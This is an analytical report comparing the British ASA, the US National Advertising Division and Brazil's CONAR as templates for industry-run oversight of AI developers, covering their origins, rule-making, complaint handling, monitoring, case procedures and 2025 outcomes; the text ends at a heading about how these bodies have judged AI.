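# Advertising self-regulatory bodies as templates for industry-run AI oversight

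## What the three bodies are and why industries created them

In advertising self-regulation, the advertising trade pays for a private body to judge adverts against agreed standards, and mostly follows its decisions. There were 48 such bodies in 2017, half of them in Europe, according to the *International Guide to Developing a Self-Regulatory Organization* (2017) from their worldwide association, the International Council for Ad Self-Regulation (ICAS). The 48 include the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) in the UK, the National Advertising Division (NAD) in the US and CONAR in Brazil, none of which can fine anyone.

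In April 2025 NAD ruled on Apple's webpage for Apple Intelligence, the AI features that Apple was promoting with the iPhone 16. The page had "Available Now" at the top, above descriptions of features that reached users in stages between October 2024 and March 2025. Some new Siri features had missed their original release date. NAD opened the case through its own monitoring, without a complaint, and recommended that Apple modify or drop the claims. By then Apple had permanently withdrawn a video demonstrating a "More Personal Siri". *National Advertising Division Recommends Apple Discontinue or Modify Availability Claims* (2025), a notice from BBB National Programs, the non-profit that runs NAD, includes Apple's closing statement. Apple wrote that it disagreed with the findings on features users already had but would follow the recommendations.

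Google, a frontier AI developer, gave way to NAD even sooner. Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, build the most capable general AI models. A single general model can write software, answer medical questions and carry out tasks on the web, so its uses fall under several existing regulators. In 2024 NAD asked whether a Google video accurately showed how well and how fast the Gemini model responded to voice and video prompts. Google took the video out of search results, and NAD closed the case without ruling on the merits (BBB National Programs, *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video Demonstrating Google Gemini*, 2024). Google conceded little, because viewers could still watch the video beside a blog post explaining how Google had made it.

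NAD has continued this work. BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes monitoring cases on AI productivity tools, phones, home appliances and a baby monitor. NAD judged them all by the same standards of truthfulness as any other advert. But it reviews only what a company tells buyers about its AI, not whether the model is dangerous.

These bodies are worth studying for AI oversight because frontier developers now do much of their safety work only because they promised to, and much of the knowledge needed to check on them sits inside the companies. Advertising offers more than sixty years of experience with private bodies that depend on the cooperation of the firms they judge. The comparison is imperfect because adverts are public and anyone can object to them, while an AI company can do risky things in its laboratory without outsiders seeing.

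### Britain: the trade writes the code and the ASA applies it

The British system has two halves. The Committee of Advertising Practice (CAP), which represents advertisers, agencies and media, writes the code, meaning the written rules that a self-regulatory body applies. The ASA investigates complaints under the code and rules on whether an advert must change or disappear. The ASA describes the industry's role as writing the codes, helping advertisers to stick to them and paying for the system, and adds that "the industry does not administer its own rules". A sister committee, BCAP, looks after the code for television and radio. (Ireland's advertising regulator has the same initials as the ASA but is a separate organisation.)

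The ASA routinely handles small, specific cases. In November 2026, for example, it banned a search advert in which the coffee company Grind promised "carbon positive delivery", because the advert did not explain that the claim relied on buying offset credits (Young, 2026, *ASA bans Grind coffee ad over "Carbon Positive Delivery" claim*).

CAP, the older half, was formed in 1961. Parliament had put adverts on commercial television under legal control when the service began in 1955, but nothing comparable covered newspapers, posters or direct mail. An official inquiry into consumer protection, the Molony Committee, was considering whether Britain needed a public agency like the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which has legal powers to act against misleading adverts. The Advertising Association, the trade's umbrella group, brought agencies, media and advertisers together to form CAP and publish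 a code. The ASA held its first meeting on 24 September 1962, according to its *Countdown to our 50th anniversary* (2012).

The Molony Committee decided against the agency. The ASA credits the industry's initiative for that decision, and although the ASA has an interest in saying so, the committee's own words support the claim. The committee concluded that the industry could deal with the problem through "effectively applied voluntary controls", but made this conditional on how the new scheme worked and on "the continued quality and independence of the Authority at its pinnacle".

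The British advertising trade had policed itself long before anyone proposed a British FTC, so the threat of state regulation does not fully explain why it created its own bodies. CAP's *History of self-regulation* traces the practice to the poster industry of the 1880s. The first advertising code followed in 1925, and from 1926 a department at the Advertising Association investigated abuses. In the early 1960s, when the government might have created its own authority, the industry added a separate one to judge cases.

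Official pressure returned in 1974. John Methven of the Office of Fair Trading, then the government's consumer watchdog, told an Advertising Association conference that the system was failing to tackle misleading adverts and that too few people had heard of it. Shirley Williams, the new minister for consumer protection, spoke at the same event. The industry responded by introducing a levy of 0.1% on the cost of advertising space and setting up a separate board to collect it. The levy gave the ASA a steady income, large enough to pay for advertising itself.

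### Self-regulation, co-regulation and the backstop

For its first quarter of a century, the ASA had no public authority to which it could refer advertisers who ignored it. Regulations made in 1988 allowed it to refer firms to the Office of Fair Trading for legal action if they persisted in misleading claims and refused to cooperate. Trading Standards, the consumer-law enforcement service, took over the role in 2013. A public authority in this position, together with the law it enforces, is a backstop for when the private body cannot get a firm to comply. ICAS compares law and self-regulation to the frame and strings of a tennis racquet. The law sets a broad principle, such as that adverts must not mislead, and the private body deals quickly with the detail of particular adverts.

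Three basic arrangements are possible, and Britain has used all of them for advertising. Under state regulation, a public authority applies legal rules itself, as British regulators did with television adverts until 2004. Under self-regulation, an industry sets up and pays for a private organisation that applies rules to the industry's firms, which submit to it voluntarily. This is how the ASA came to judge posters and newspaper adverts. Under co-regulation, a private body applies rules under powers or duties that a public regulator has given it.

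British broadcast advertising moved from state regulation to co-regulation in November 2004, when Ofcom, the communications regulator, contracted out the day-to-day judging of television and radio adverts to the ASA. Ofcom is still legally responsible. It approves major changes to the broadcast code and monitors the arrangement through reporting duties and performance indicators. The ASA can also refer broadcasters to Ofcom, though it says this is extremely rare. A company that runs the same campaign on posters and television would probably not notice a difference, since the ASA judges both, but a public regulator is accountable only for the television adverts.

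Even on the voluntary side, private rules and public law overlap. Most of the code's rules on misleading adverts derive from consumer protection law, and CAP and BCAP updated them when the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 came into force in April 2025. The ASA also counts as the "established means" of keeping advertisers within that law, so it normally tries to resolve problems first, and very few cases reach the courts. Anyone who cites the ASA as proof of what voluntary bodies can do should mention how much public work it does.

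Capture occurs when a regulator comes to favor the interests of the firms it oversees. The term is awkward for a body that those firms created. The industry influences the British code by design, since CAP's members come from the industry. The fair question about the ASA is whether that influence also reaches its rulings, through its funding or the choice of judges.

### The United States: an investigator and an appeal board

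The American system began on 18 May 1971. It also has two parts, but both judge cases, whereas in Britain one part writes the rules and the other judges. NAD monitors national advertising, hears disputes between competitors, and decides cases after weighing the evidence. A party that disagrees can appeal to the National Advertising Review Board (NARB). In 2025 NAD had 185 cases and NARB had 16, including those still pending. NAD publishes the outcome of its cases, and its decisions serve as precedent.

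BBB National Programs' *50 Years of Advertising Industry Self-Regulation* traces the industry's self-regulation to the consumerism of the 1960s, a movement that demanded stronger protection for buyers and made well-publicised attacks on business. Advertising's leaders rejected the general indictment but accepted that there was enough evidence of poor, and sometimes indefensible, practice to justify action. The trade associations of the agencies and the advertisers, together with the American Advertising Federation, worked out a plan for self-regulation with the Council of Better Business Bureaus, from which BBB National Programs descends.

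This anniversary history, written by the organisation it celebrates, names no bill that the founders were trying to stop. The sequence is clearer in a later offshoot, the Children's Advertising Review Unit. Under pressure from consumer groups, the FTC set up a subcommittee to draft a code for advertising to children, and the advertising industry responded by creating the unit in June 1974.

British advertisers were trying to head off an agency that did not yet exist, while American advertisers had lived with the FTC for decades and had reason to fear that it would become more active. NAD therefore developed alongside a public regulator with legal powers, and the two have divided the field between them. FTC commissioner Mark Meador described the division in a post that the NAD annual report reprints: "The FTC enforces advertising laws, and the NAD enforces advertising norms". Meador also wrote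 that industry self-regulation is better for everyone than government regulation. That is a striking view for a serving regulator, and such praise comes partly from political conviction.

NAD and NARB did not decline in the 1980s, when pressure from regulators eased. Under the Reagan administration, the FTC changed its priorities, and efforts to increase the regulation of advertising to children lost ground. BBB National Programs describes NAD and NARB as working in tandem with the FTC in those years. This suggests that a self-regulatory body may not need a constant threat to keep it going. But it is weak evidence about how one would fare with no public regulator, because the FTC had only become less aggressive and kept its powers.

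### Brazil: a code against censorship, and other reasons

CONAR, Brazil's National Council for Advertising Self-Regulation, both writes rules and judges cases, but does so through separate councils. Its Content Council approves changes to the code, according to CONAR's announcement of new rules for betting adverts, and its Ethics Council decides cases. According to Duran's *Introduction to Conar*, a guide for foreign businesses, the Ethics Council has 180 volunteer members from the advertising trade and civil society, who sit on eight boards in five cities. The code was approved at the third Brazilian advertising congress in 1978, and CONAR was founded in 1980 and then took charge of it, according to Morales, Silva and Bezerra (2016) in *40 anos da autorregulamentação publicitária no Brasil*.

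CONAR describes its founding as a defence of freedom of expression, in an account that Duran retells. In the late 1970s Brazil's military dictatorship was preparing a law under which no advert could appear until a government department had certified that it complied. The advertising industry proposed to regulate itself instead. Its code was well received in Brasília, and within a few months advertisers, agencies and media had agreed to be bound by it. The threat of prior approval in this account was much heavier than the one British or American advertisers faced.

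Historians of Brazilian advertising have found the origins more mixed. Bezerra (2015) concluded from interviews and the trade press of the period that the causes included resistance to the dictatorship's censorship, the growing strength of the sector's associations, foreign influence, and the industry's support for the anti-state arguments common as Brazil moved back toward democracy. The foreign influence is visible in the code's preamble, which cites the International Chamber of Commerce's advertising code, first adopted in 1937, and the recommendations of a 1976 world advertising congress in Buenos Aires. The British CAP names the same 1937 code as a benchmark for many national systems.

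Rodrigues, Costa and Hemais (2021), in *Three historical narratives on advertising self-control in Brazil*, go further and argue that CONAR strategically revised its founding story to gain legitimacy as the political setting changed. They compared official and unofficial versions and sorted them into three periods: the military years from 1976 to 1980, the return to democracy from 1981 to 1991, and the years since 2005. Each version gives a different reason for self-regulation. Some revision is unsurprising, because a story about outwitting the government's censors would have been awkward to tell while the generals were still in office. But the revisions make the censorship story, taken alone, poor evidence that industries regulate themselves because of a threat from the state.

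The evidence still supports the weaker claim that the threat of government intervention contributed to the Brazilian code. Bezerra lists fear of censorship among the causes, and Morales and colleagues also describe the 1978 code as a counter to proposals for official inspection of adverts. The threat probably explains the code's timing better than its form, since Brazilian advertisers had foreign models to follow. Advertisers in Brazil, Britain and the United States also had trade associations strong enough to get their members to cooperate. That condition is easy to overlook because the associations existed before any government began to threaten.

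## Who writes the rules and how cases arrive

### How the rules are made

CAP, whose members are trade bodies and some other organisations, takes advice on the British code from panels. An Industry Advisory Panel gives the trade's practical view, and the Advertising Advisory Committee comments on possible rule changes from the consumer's side. The committee only advises, so consumers can influence the code but cannot veto it.

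Before changing a rule or issuing major guidance, CAP consults the industry and the public. In 2025 it had to explain how the ASA would apply a new law on adverts for less healthy food, which bans paid online adverts for such products and keeps them off television between 5.30am and 9pm. According to the *ASA & CAP Annual Report 2025*, CAP had already consulted once when lawyers advised that the law did not clearly exempt brand adverts, which promote a company without showing a particular product. Successive governments had meant to exempt them. The legal risk left CAP, a trade committee, little choice but to take the more cautious reading, which its members liked least, and it consulted again. CAP could fill in the detail of the law, but only the government could settle what the law covered. Ministers then confirmed the exemption, promised to write it into law and delayed the start until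 January 2026. CAP paused, consulted a third time over the summer and published its guidance in December, while the ASA and Ofcom formally approved the arrangements for applying it.

The ASA's rulings also develop the rules. In July 2025 it banned an advert from the online pharmacy HealthExpress that named no drug but offered a 10% discount on a "once-a-week" treatment and showed part of an injection pen. British rules forbid advertising prescription-only medicines to the public, and the ASA decided that every injectable weight-loss treatment counts as prescription-only, even if the advert doesn't name it. The ruling gave clinics selling the injections a clearer rule without CAP having to rewrite the code.

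The International Chamber of Commerce code asks for adverts to be legal, decent, honest and truthful. Brazil's code, the *Código Brasileiro de Autorregulamentação Publicitária*, follows it and cites it in the preamble. Article 1 requires every advert to be respectful, honest and truthful and to comply with the country's laws. Associations of newspapers, broadcasters, magazines and billboard owners signed the Brazilian code, and groups for pay television, the internet and direct marketing joined later.

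CONAR still looks abroad when it adds rules. Its *Publicidade de Apostas* (2025), a presentation to the Brazilian Senate, describes how it wrote Annex X, the code's chapter on betting. CONAR signed agreements with two betting-industry associations in June 2023 and set up a working group in August. By December the group had compared foreign rules, drafted a text and consulted the industry and the government's betting regulator. CONAR told the senators that it had accepted every suggestion, so the industry and the regulator probably either wanted similar things or asked for little.

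The Content Council tightened Annex X in August 2026. According to CONAR, the working group this time also drew on hundreds of consumer submissions and the Ethics Council's past rulings. Betting firms could previously choose among ten warning messages. Now they must use one of three that federal regulations prescribe, such as "Gambling is not an investment", and it must fill at least a tenth of the advert (Demarest, *CONAR reinforces advertising restrictions in the betting market*, 2026), so the state wrote the most visible part of a private rule. Eduardo Simon, who chaired the meeting, runs an advertising group, Galeria Holding. He became CONAR's president in July at the head of the only slate of candidates (Sacchitiello, *Eduardo Simon é eleito presidente do Conar*, 2026).

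NAD has no general code of this kind. Its written procedures cover how a case runs. For the substance, it relies on US advertising law, especially the FTC's standards, and on its own past decisions. For a "Made in USA" claim, for example, NAD starts from the FTC's test that "all or virtually all" of the product must be American. BBB National Programs keeps an archive of more than 6,000 cases going back to the 1970s and calls NAD's decisions the largest single body of decisions interpreting US advertising law. If so, Commissioner Meador's division between an FTC that enforces laws and an NAD that enforces norms is too simple, because NAD spends much of its time working out what the law requires. It also often rules on new kinds of advert before regulators have issued guidance.

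NAD relies on precedent, so it can only develop its rules on questions that somebody brings to it or that it raises itself. The people who file cases therefore help decide which rules exist.

### Complaints from the public

In 2025 the ASA resolved more than 40,000 complaints, "overwhelmingly from the public", concerning 25,397 adverts. That is an average of about 1.6 per advert, so an advert can come to the ASA's attention without drawing many complaints.

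Members of the public also start most of CONAR's cases. Consumers, public authorities and member companies can all complain, and CONAR can open cases itself. The law firm Machado Meyer counted more than 180 cases that CONAR judged in 2024 and examined 131 of them, using decisions on CONAR's website. Consumers had prompted 85 (65%), companies 22 and CONAR itself 24. These figures leave out some categories of case and don't count public authorities separately, but the consumers' lead is large enough that the missing cases probably would not overturn it. Complaints to CONAR rose by 17% that year, and nearly half the cases concerned whether an advert had described its product truthfully, according to Demarest's *CONAR publishes 2024 activity report* (2025).

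In June 2026, CONAR opened investigations after football viewers objected to promotions for the betting firms KTO, Betnacional and Bet365 during live World Cup broadcasts on the streaming channel CazéTV (InfoMoney, *Conar abre investigações e concede liminar contra anúncios de apostas na CazéTV* (2026)). In August, it began accepting complaints through WhatsApp (the trade paper Meio e Mensagem, *Conar abre canal de denúncias ao público via WhatsApp* (2026)).

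The way public authorities refer cases is also becoming more formal. In September 2025 CONAR and the Finance Ministry's betting secretariat agreed on a channel for passing on irregular betting adverts. In July 2026 CONAR and the government reached a wider agreement to exchange information and act against irregular advertising (Fulgêncio (2026), in *Conar e Governo firmam parceria para publicidade digital*).

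Complaints work well for harms people can see. Anyone watching the World Cup can spot a betting promotion and object, but a shopper who reads that a supplement improves concentration cannot test the claim and may never suspect it. Missing information is even harder to notice. When the ASA checked online adverts for alcohol-free drinks, many did not give clear information about alcohol content, which matters to people who avoid alcohol but is easy for everyone else to overlook. The law firm RPC calls such failures "invisible" in *ASA & CAP 2025 Annual Report* (2026), because they seldom draw complaints and companies have tended to treat them as low risk. Online targeting makes the problem worse, since an advert may reach only the people least likely to question it.

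### Challenges from rivals

Most of NAD's cases come from companies complaining about their competitors. Of the 143 cases it closed in 2025, 106 came from competitors, 34 from its own monitoring, three from public interest groups and none from consumers. The total includes 24 compliance reviews, in which NAD checks whether an advertiser did what it had agreed to do. All but one of those reviews followed a competitor's challenge. Without the reviews, competitors brought 83 of 119 cases, or 70%.

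The same companies appear repeatedly in BBB National Programs' lists of the parties to each case. Seventeen of the new challenges concerned telecoms, and 11 of those were between the mobile networks AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon. GuruNanda, which sells mouthwash and whitening strips, brought four cases against Procter & Gamble and two against the owner of the Lumineux brand, which had itself challenged GuruNanda.

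Weight-loss drugs show how much the source of a case affects what a self-regulatory body examines. In Britain, the ASA found adverts for prescription injections through its own monitoring, which it used because it was concerned about the people who saw them. In the United States, the drugmakers Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk filed nine of the challenges that NAD closed in 2025. All nine were against clinics, pharmacies and online sellers offering compounded versions of their drugs, which pharmacies mix themselves. Both approaches can remove a misleading advert, but the drugmakers had no reason to ask NAD to examine their own advertising.

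Anyone may file a challenge, including consumers and charities. The paperwork is a likelier explanation for the absence of consumers than the filing fee, which applies to companies, rises with their revenue and can be waived for hardship. A challenger in a standard case has to list the claims, explain why they mislead and attach any available evidence, such as laboratory tests or consumer surveys. Companies with lawyers and laboratories can do this easily, but outsiders can manage it too. In one of the three public interest cases, Animal Partisan, an animal-protection group, challenged claims by Certified Angus Beef, though NAD found the claims supported.

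Unlike the public, a competing manufacturer understands the product, can test the claim and is willing to pay to have it examined. But companies challenge adverts that take sales from them, and some false claims do not harm any competitor. If every firm in a market exaggerates in the same way, none has much reason to ask NAD for a ruling that would apply to all of them. A competitor may also file a weak case just to burden a rival.

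The AI cases suggest that this gap is real. Apple and Microsoft have competitors with plenty of money for lawyers, yet NAD itself, not a competitor, opened the cases it closed in 2025 on Apple Intelligence and on Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot.

### Monitoring without a complaint

NAD opens about a fifth to a quarter of its cases itself. It gives priority to adverts that target vulnerable people, exploit fear or misunderstanding, raise new issues, fall into gaps left by the FTC and state attorneys general, or make claims that consumers cannot check. Of the 33 new monitoring cases it closed in 2025, 12 concerned influencers, nine concerned health and four concerned AI. In one of the AI cases, the advertiser claimed an objective gain in productivity, and customers who felt more productive would have had no reason to complain, but the advertiser's study had measured only how productive people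 thought they were.

The ASA monitors on a far larger scale. Its Active Ad Monitoring system works as a loop:

1. The system captures online adverts by the million.
2. AI software screens them.
3. The software flags adverts that may break the rules.
4. Human experts review the flagged adverts.
5. The experts identify the real problems and the ASA takes action.
6. Staff feed what they have learned back into the system.

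The system processed nearly 60 million adverts in 2025, up from 28 million in 2024. The 2025 total is more than 2,000 times the number of adverts that drew complaints, but the two figures measure different work, because software screened the 60 million and humans looked at only a small part of them.

For a study of alcohol advertising in early 2025, the system collected every paid alcohol advert it could capture from social media, search results and websites, nearly 6,000 in total. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, assessed them against all the rules on alcohol, and ASA staff reviewed the ones the models flagged. Most of the adverts appeared to comply. For a study of influencers, the system collected 50,000 posts from 509 accounts on Instagram and TikTok, and staff checked a sample of the flagged adverts.

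The ASA has shifted resources from complaints casework to proactive work such as monitoring. In 2012 it spent 5% of its regulatory resources on proactive work and 67% on complaints casework. By the end of 2025 the shares were 45% and 38%. These percentages measure effort, not the number of cases, so they don't show what share of the ASA's rulings comes from monitoring. Guy Parker, the ASA's chief executive, thinks the shift can go further but warns against cutting complaints work "too far or too fast".

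CONAR has taken the same approach with fewer adverts. In September 2023 it adopted a semi-automated tool that the French and Indian self-regulatory bodies also use. During 2024 and the first months of 2025 it checked 16,550 social media posts and 1,680 hours of television, and sent 2,012 notices about possible breaches and adverts for illegal betting sites. It publishes reports on its monitoring rounds, so outsiders can see what it looked for.

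Monitoring also misses problems. Staff choose the subjects, so a problem they haven't thought of can go unexamined for years, whereas a single viewer can raise it with a complaint. Human reviewers never see a bad advert that the software fails to flag unless they also check some of the adverts it passed. The ASA's system covers only the online adverts it can capture.

Software is better at finding claims than at judging them. Adam Davison, the ASA's director of data science, writes that AI tools cannot replace many of the "subtle and subjective judgements" that staff make. A scan can pick out adverts that promise rapid weight loss, but somebody has to ask the advertiser for evidence to find out whether the promise is true.

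## How a case is decided and appealed

When a complaint or a scan turns up a doubtful claim, all three bodies require the advertiser to show that it holds. Advertisers must already have evidence for any factual claim they make in an advert, and they must produce this evidence, called substantiation, when the self-regulatory body asks. The complainant does not have to prove the claim false.

The British code requires documentary evidence for every claim that evidence could prove or disprove. Under the ASA's *Non-broadcast Complaint Handling Procedures* (last revised May 2026), an advertiser that relies on research must supply full copies and highlight the relevant passages, because an abstract is not usually enough. Article 27 of Brazil's code requires advertisers and agencies to supply proof of factual claims on request. Two lawyers who practise at NAD write in BakerHostetler's *NAD Trips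 and Tricks 2026* (2026) that the burden there resembles the one advertisers face when a public authority challenges them.

The rule puts the burden of proof on the seller, who can bear it more easily than a shopper and should have checked the evidence before making the claim. A ruling against a claim means only that the evidence for it was missing or weak, and the claim may still turn out to be true.

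The rule only applies to factual claims, so some cases depend on whether the advertiser made one. BakerHostetler's lawyers once challenged a beer advert that said beer shouldn't taste like water. They argued that it implied the rival beer did taste like water, and that the brewer therefore needed a taste test. The brewer replied that the line was a joke nobody would take seriously. NAD found that the advert did make the claim and, since the brewer had no taste test, recommended dropping it.

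Challengers still tend to file whatever evidence they have. The lawyers advise this too, but warn that if a challenger files too much, NAD may examine the quality of the challenger's tests instead of the advertiser's.

### A challenge at NAD

A company starts a case by filing its letter online. Under BBB National Programs' *The Advertising Industry's Process of Voluntary Self-Regulation* (2025), NAD tells the advertiser who the challenger is, and a law firm cannot file without naming its client. NAD turns away local adverts, disputes already before a court, political adverts and questions of taste or morality. It can also close a case that is too technical for it to analyse meaningfully.

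The challenger chooses one of several tracks. Fees depend on its revenue, and companies that BBB National Programs calls National Partners pay 20% less. The fees below come from the organization's filing page and are about 5% higher than those in the July 2025 procedures.

| Track | Suited to | Length of each letter | Fee | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWIFT-Disclosure | Whether a disclosure is clear enough | Letter optional, up to 5 pages | $11,760 to $14,700 | 20 business days from the start |
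| SWIFT | One issue with simple evidence | Up to 5 pages | $12,600 to $55,650 | 20 business days from the start |
| Standard | Several issues about one product or line | Up to 20 pages | $8,400 to $50,400 | 20 business days after the final meeting |
| Complex | Complex evidence, or many claims about different products | Up to 30 pages | $25,200 to $82,950 | 30 business days after the final meeting |

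On the standard track, the advertiser has 15 business days to answer with its evidence. The challenger then has 10 to reply, and the advertiser has 10 more for a final response. NAD may meet each side within the next 15 business days, usually separately, and neither side can bring new evidence to a meeting unless NAD has asked for it. NAD then has 20 business days to write its decision. These limits add up to 70 business days, or 14 weeks, but BakerHostetler's lawyers say a full case takes about six months, so cases evidently overrun the timetable. A challenger can shorten the process by giving up its right to reply.

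NAD cannot order either side to hand over documents, so it sees only what each side chooses to file. FTC staff, by contrast, would ask for every report, draft and piece of raw data behind a test. Advertisers used to exploit this by filing as little as possible, partly to keep information from a competitor. That has become risky because in several recent cases NAD ruled against an advertiser when it could not judge whether the testing was sound. BakerHostetler now advises clients to submit the full method and report.

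A challenger must show the advertiser everything it submits to NAD. The advertiser can withhold proprietary data from the challenger if it supplies a comprehensive summary of the method and results, though it cannot withhold research into how consumers understood the advert. NAD once allowed little of this secrecy, but later gave advertisers the benefit of the doubt, which left challengers unable to respond properly. In a recent case about hair colour, the advertiser wanted to file its results without its test methods, and the challenger had to negotiate for a fuller summary. NAD now reserves the right to disregard confidential evidence if the challenger cannot respond to it substantively.

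This seems a reasonable compromise. NAD's small staff judges claims about everything from mattresses to prescription drugs, and a competitor's scientists may spot a flaw that NAD's lawyers would miss. But some advertisers must choose between revealing a method and losing the case.

### The fast and complex tracks

SWIFT stands for Single Well-defined Issue Fast Track. NAD decides within two business days whether a case is suitable, and the advertiser then has four business days to object and ten to send its full answer. The challenger gets no written reply. NAD can ask both sides for more information, which may extend the usual 20 business days by up to ten.

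At first SWIFT covered only claims that an advert made explicitly, and the parties spent much of their effort arguing about which claims were explicit. NAD later allowed implied claims too. The beer case went through SWIFT because the brewer had no study that would have needed longer analysis.

A company with at least $5 billion in revenue pays more for a SWIFT decision on one issue than for a standard case on several. Some companies pay the higher price because they can use the decision to warn a competitor making similar claims elsewhere. Procter & Gamble recently used several SWIFT cases to get guidance on how people who earn commission by promoting products on TikTok must disclose that commission.

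The complex track is for cases such as those involving several clinical trials. The parties agree a timetable with NAD, which gives them its view of the evidence partway through so that an advertiser can explain a weak study or send a better one. An advertiser in a standard case can ask to transfer to this track, at a price of $27,000, or $21,600 for a National Partner. In 2025 NAD closed 87 standard cases and 26 SWIFT cases but only six complex ones. BakerHostetler's lawyers point out that challengers have little reason to pay more for a slower answer.

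### Decision and appeal in the United States

NAD gives its standard and complex decisions to the advertiser first. The advertiser has five business days to say whether it will comply or appeal, and may add half a page of comment that does not reargue the case. NAD then publishes the decision and issues a press release. The decision recommends changes and does not find that anyone has broken the law. Summaries are free, but outsiders generally need a subscription to read the full text, so the public can see the result more easily than the reasoning.

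Both sides must keep the case confidential until then, and afterwards neither may use the decision to promote itself. In one case, NAD excluded a challenger from the advertiser's appeal after the challenger sent the decision to important customers while negotiating shelf space with them. The rule gives companies less reason to file cases for publicity, but it also means shoppers are unlikely to hear about a ruling from the company that won it.

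An advertiser has an automatic right to appeal to NARB, for a fee of $27,000 to $38,500 under the July 2025 procedures. A challenger must first persuade NARB's chair that a different result is substantially likely. A challenger cannot appeal on the SWIFT track.

A NARB panel normally has five members, most of them from advertisers, and needs three votes to decide. It considers only the evidence that NAD had, but the parties can make new arguments, and the panel does not defer to NAD's findings. An advertiser that withheld a good study from NAD cannot use it on appeal, which gives it another reason to submit all its evidence at the start.

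### The ASA's routes, from a quick closure to a ruling

Complaining to the ASA is free. Complainants normally have three months from the advert's last appearance to complain, and the ASA asks them to keep to three points. Competitors must first write to the advertiser and allow five working days for a proper response. The ASA names competitors in the case but normally keeps members of the public anonymous.

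Staff then decide how much effort a complaint deserves. They weigh the harm, the risk of doing nothing, the likely effect of stepping in and the resources it would take. The ASA sets a target for each route, in working days from receipt of the complaint:

| Route | What happens | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Outside remit | Staff close the complaint or direct it elsewhere | 10 |
| No additional investigation | Staff close the complaint | 15 |
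| No additional investigation after Council decision | The ASA Council, its jury, agrees that there is no case | 20 |
| Advice notice | Staff explain the rules to the advertiser without asking for a promise | 25 |
| Informal investigation | The advertiser promises to change or withdraw the advert | 35 |
| Formal investigation | The Council issues a published ruling | 60 for simple cases of harm or offence, 115 for all others |

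The ASA prefers persuasion, so it often investigates informally. Once the advertiser promises to fix the advert, the ASA closes the case and publishes the advertiser's name without a ruling. This saves time, but it leaves no reasoned decision for other advertisers to learn from. The ASA keeps formal investigations for more serious complaints, advertisers who seem unwilling or unable to comply, and cases where it needs to settle a policy. People who complain online about an advert that staff decide not to pursue usually receive an automatic reference number and hear nothing more.

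In a formal investigation, the ASA sends the advertiser a summary of the complaint and the rules in question, sometimes with an early view of the likely outcome. The advertiser has seven working days to respond with all its evidence, or five in simpler cases of harm or offence. Late evidence counts only if the advertiser could not reasonably have foreseen needing it. Under the code, the advertiser should have assembled its proof before running the advert, and seven days is short for a company that has not.

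Staff then write a draft recommendation and send it to the advertiser and the main complainant, who have five working days to comment. The ASA Council decides from the written material, without a hearing, and can reject the recommendation or ask for more investigation. An advertiser therefore needs to defend itself fully even if the draft favours it. The ASA usually publishes the ruling within 14 days of the Council's decision and keeps it online for five years. If an advert is likely to harm the public, the ASA can direct the advertiser to change or withdraw it while the investigation continues.

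Either side has 21 days from the ASA's letter about the decision to ask the Independent Reviewer to look at it. They must have evidence that they could not reasonably have provided earlier, or show a substantial flaw in the decision or the process. The Reviewer asks the ASA's chief executive to respond to the request, and can then reject it, correct small errors or send the case back to the Council, overseeing a new investigation if necessary. Since 29 May 2026, under the ASA's *Updates to complaint handling procedures* (2026), the Reviewer can also decline a request that meets these conditions if a review would not substantially change the outcome.

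The Council need not accept the Reviewer's recommendation, and its second decision is final. This makes review weaker in Britain than in the United States, where different people decide the case again. Someone whose only objection is that the Council weighed the evidence badly has to present this as a substantial flaw. But a member of the public can get a review on the same terms as a company, while in the United States a challenger needs permission to appeal and normally has to pay.

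### CONAR's rapporteur and chambers

CONAR gives each case to a rapporteur, a member of its Ethics Council who studies the complaint and the advertiser's defence and recommends a decision. One of the council's chambers then hears the case and votes. The parties can address the chamber, which the ASA does not allow.

If a harmful advert would finish its run before the chamber could rule, the rapporteur can recommend suspending it at once. In June 2026 CONAR issued an interim order over the betting promotions on CazéTV during the World Cup, which would have ended before many ordinary cases were decided. The ASA can also suspend an advert for this reason, whereas NAD has only its fast track.

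In Brazil, a party that loses a CONAR case can appeal to a special appeals chamber and, in some cases, from there to the full Ethics Council. Both bodies are part of CONAR.

### What NAD decided in 2025

NAD closed 143 cases in 2025 and ruled on the advert itself in 92 of them, according to the annual report from BBB National Programs. The advertiser supported all the disputed claims in six of the 92 cases and had to modify or drop the claims in 58. The result was mixed in 28. The report abbreviates these outcomes, and the abbreviations match the headings for published decisions in NAD's procedures. The other 51 cases were compliance checks, administrative closures and referrals to public authorities.

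So 86 of the 92 advertisers, or 93%, had to change something. This does not show that about 93% of American advertising is misleading, because the cases are not a representative sample. Competitors pay thousands of dollars to challenge an advert, so they choose ones they expect to defeat, and NAD's own staff pick adverts that already look doubtful. The advertiser then bears the burden of proof, and a single weak claim among several good ones puts a case in the mixed group. Some of the 58 may be adverts that companies abandoned before NAD had weighed the evidence, since the heading covers both modified and discontinued claims.

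The nine challenges that Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk brought against sellers of compounded weight-loss drugs show how this selection works. Eight ended with NAD recommending changes, and the ninth went to a public authority. Readers can learn almost nothing about drug advertising in general from these cases, because two companies with a strong commercial interest chose every target.

In 2025, advertisers rarely had every claim supported, whether the case came from a competitor or from NAD's own monitoring. It happened in five of 65 decisions on competitors' challenges and in none of the 24 on monitoring cases. An article in the National Law Review suggests that monitoring cases can be easier to defend because no determined competitor is pressing them, though it also warns that NAD opens one only when it has a real concern. The 2025 results are more consistent with the warning.

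Of the six cases that advertisers won completely, Procter & Gamble won three, all brought by GuruNanda over Crest products. Verizon and T-Mobile each won one against the other, and Certified Angus Beef won the sixth. Most of these are large companies that can afford to test their claims before making them. Six cases are too few to prove that the substantiation rule favours big firms, but it very likely helps them somewhat.

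The annual report contradicts itself on appeals. Its summary table shows NARB hearing eight appeals and upholding NAD in all eight. Its list of individual panels shows six decisions upheld, one upheld in part and one overturned. The list is probably more reliable because it names each case. According to the list, NARB overturned the decision on Charter's challenge to T-Mobile's mobile service and upheld in part the decision on one of Verizon's challenges to T-Mobile. Two more entries on the list have no result and are probably the two appeals that the table records as denied.

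Whichever count is right, NAD usually wins on appeal. An appeal costs about $30,000, so advertisers have reason to appeal only decisions they think are wrong, which makes NAD's record more impressive. But a panel drawn largely from the same trade and working from the same file might agree with NAD anyway. Eight cases are too few to show whether NAD wins more because its decisions are sound or because the panel is inclined to agree with it.

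### How the bodies have judged AI

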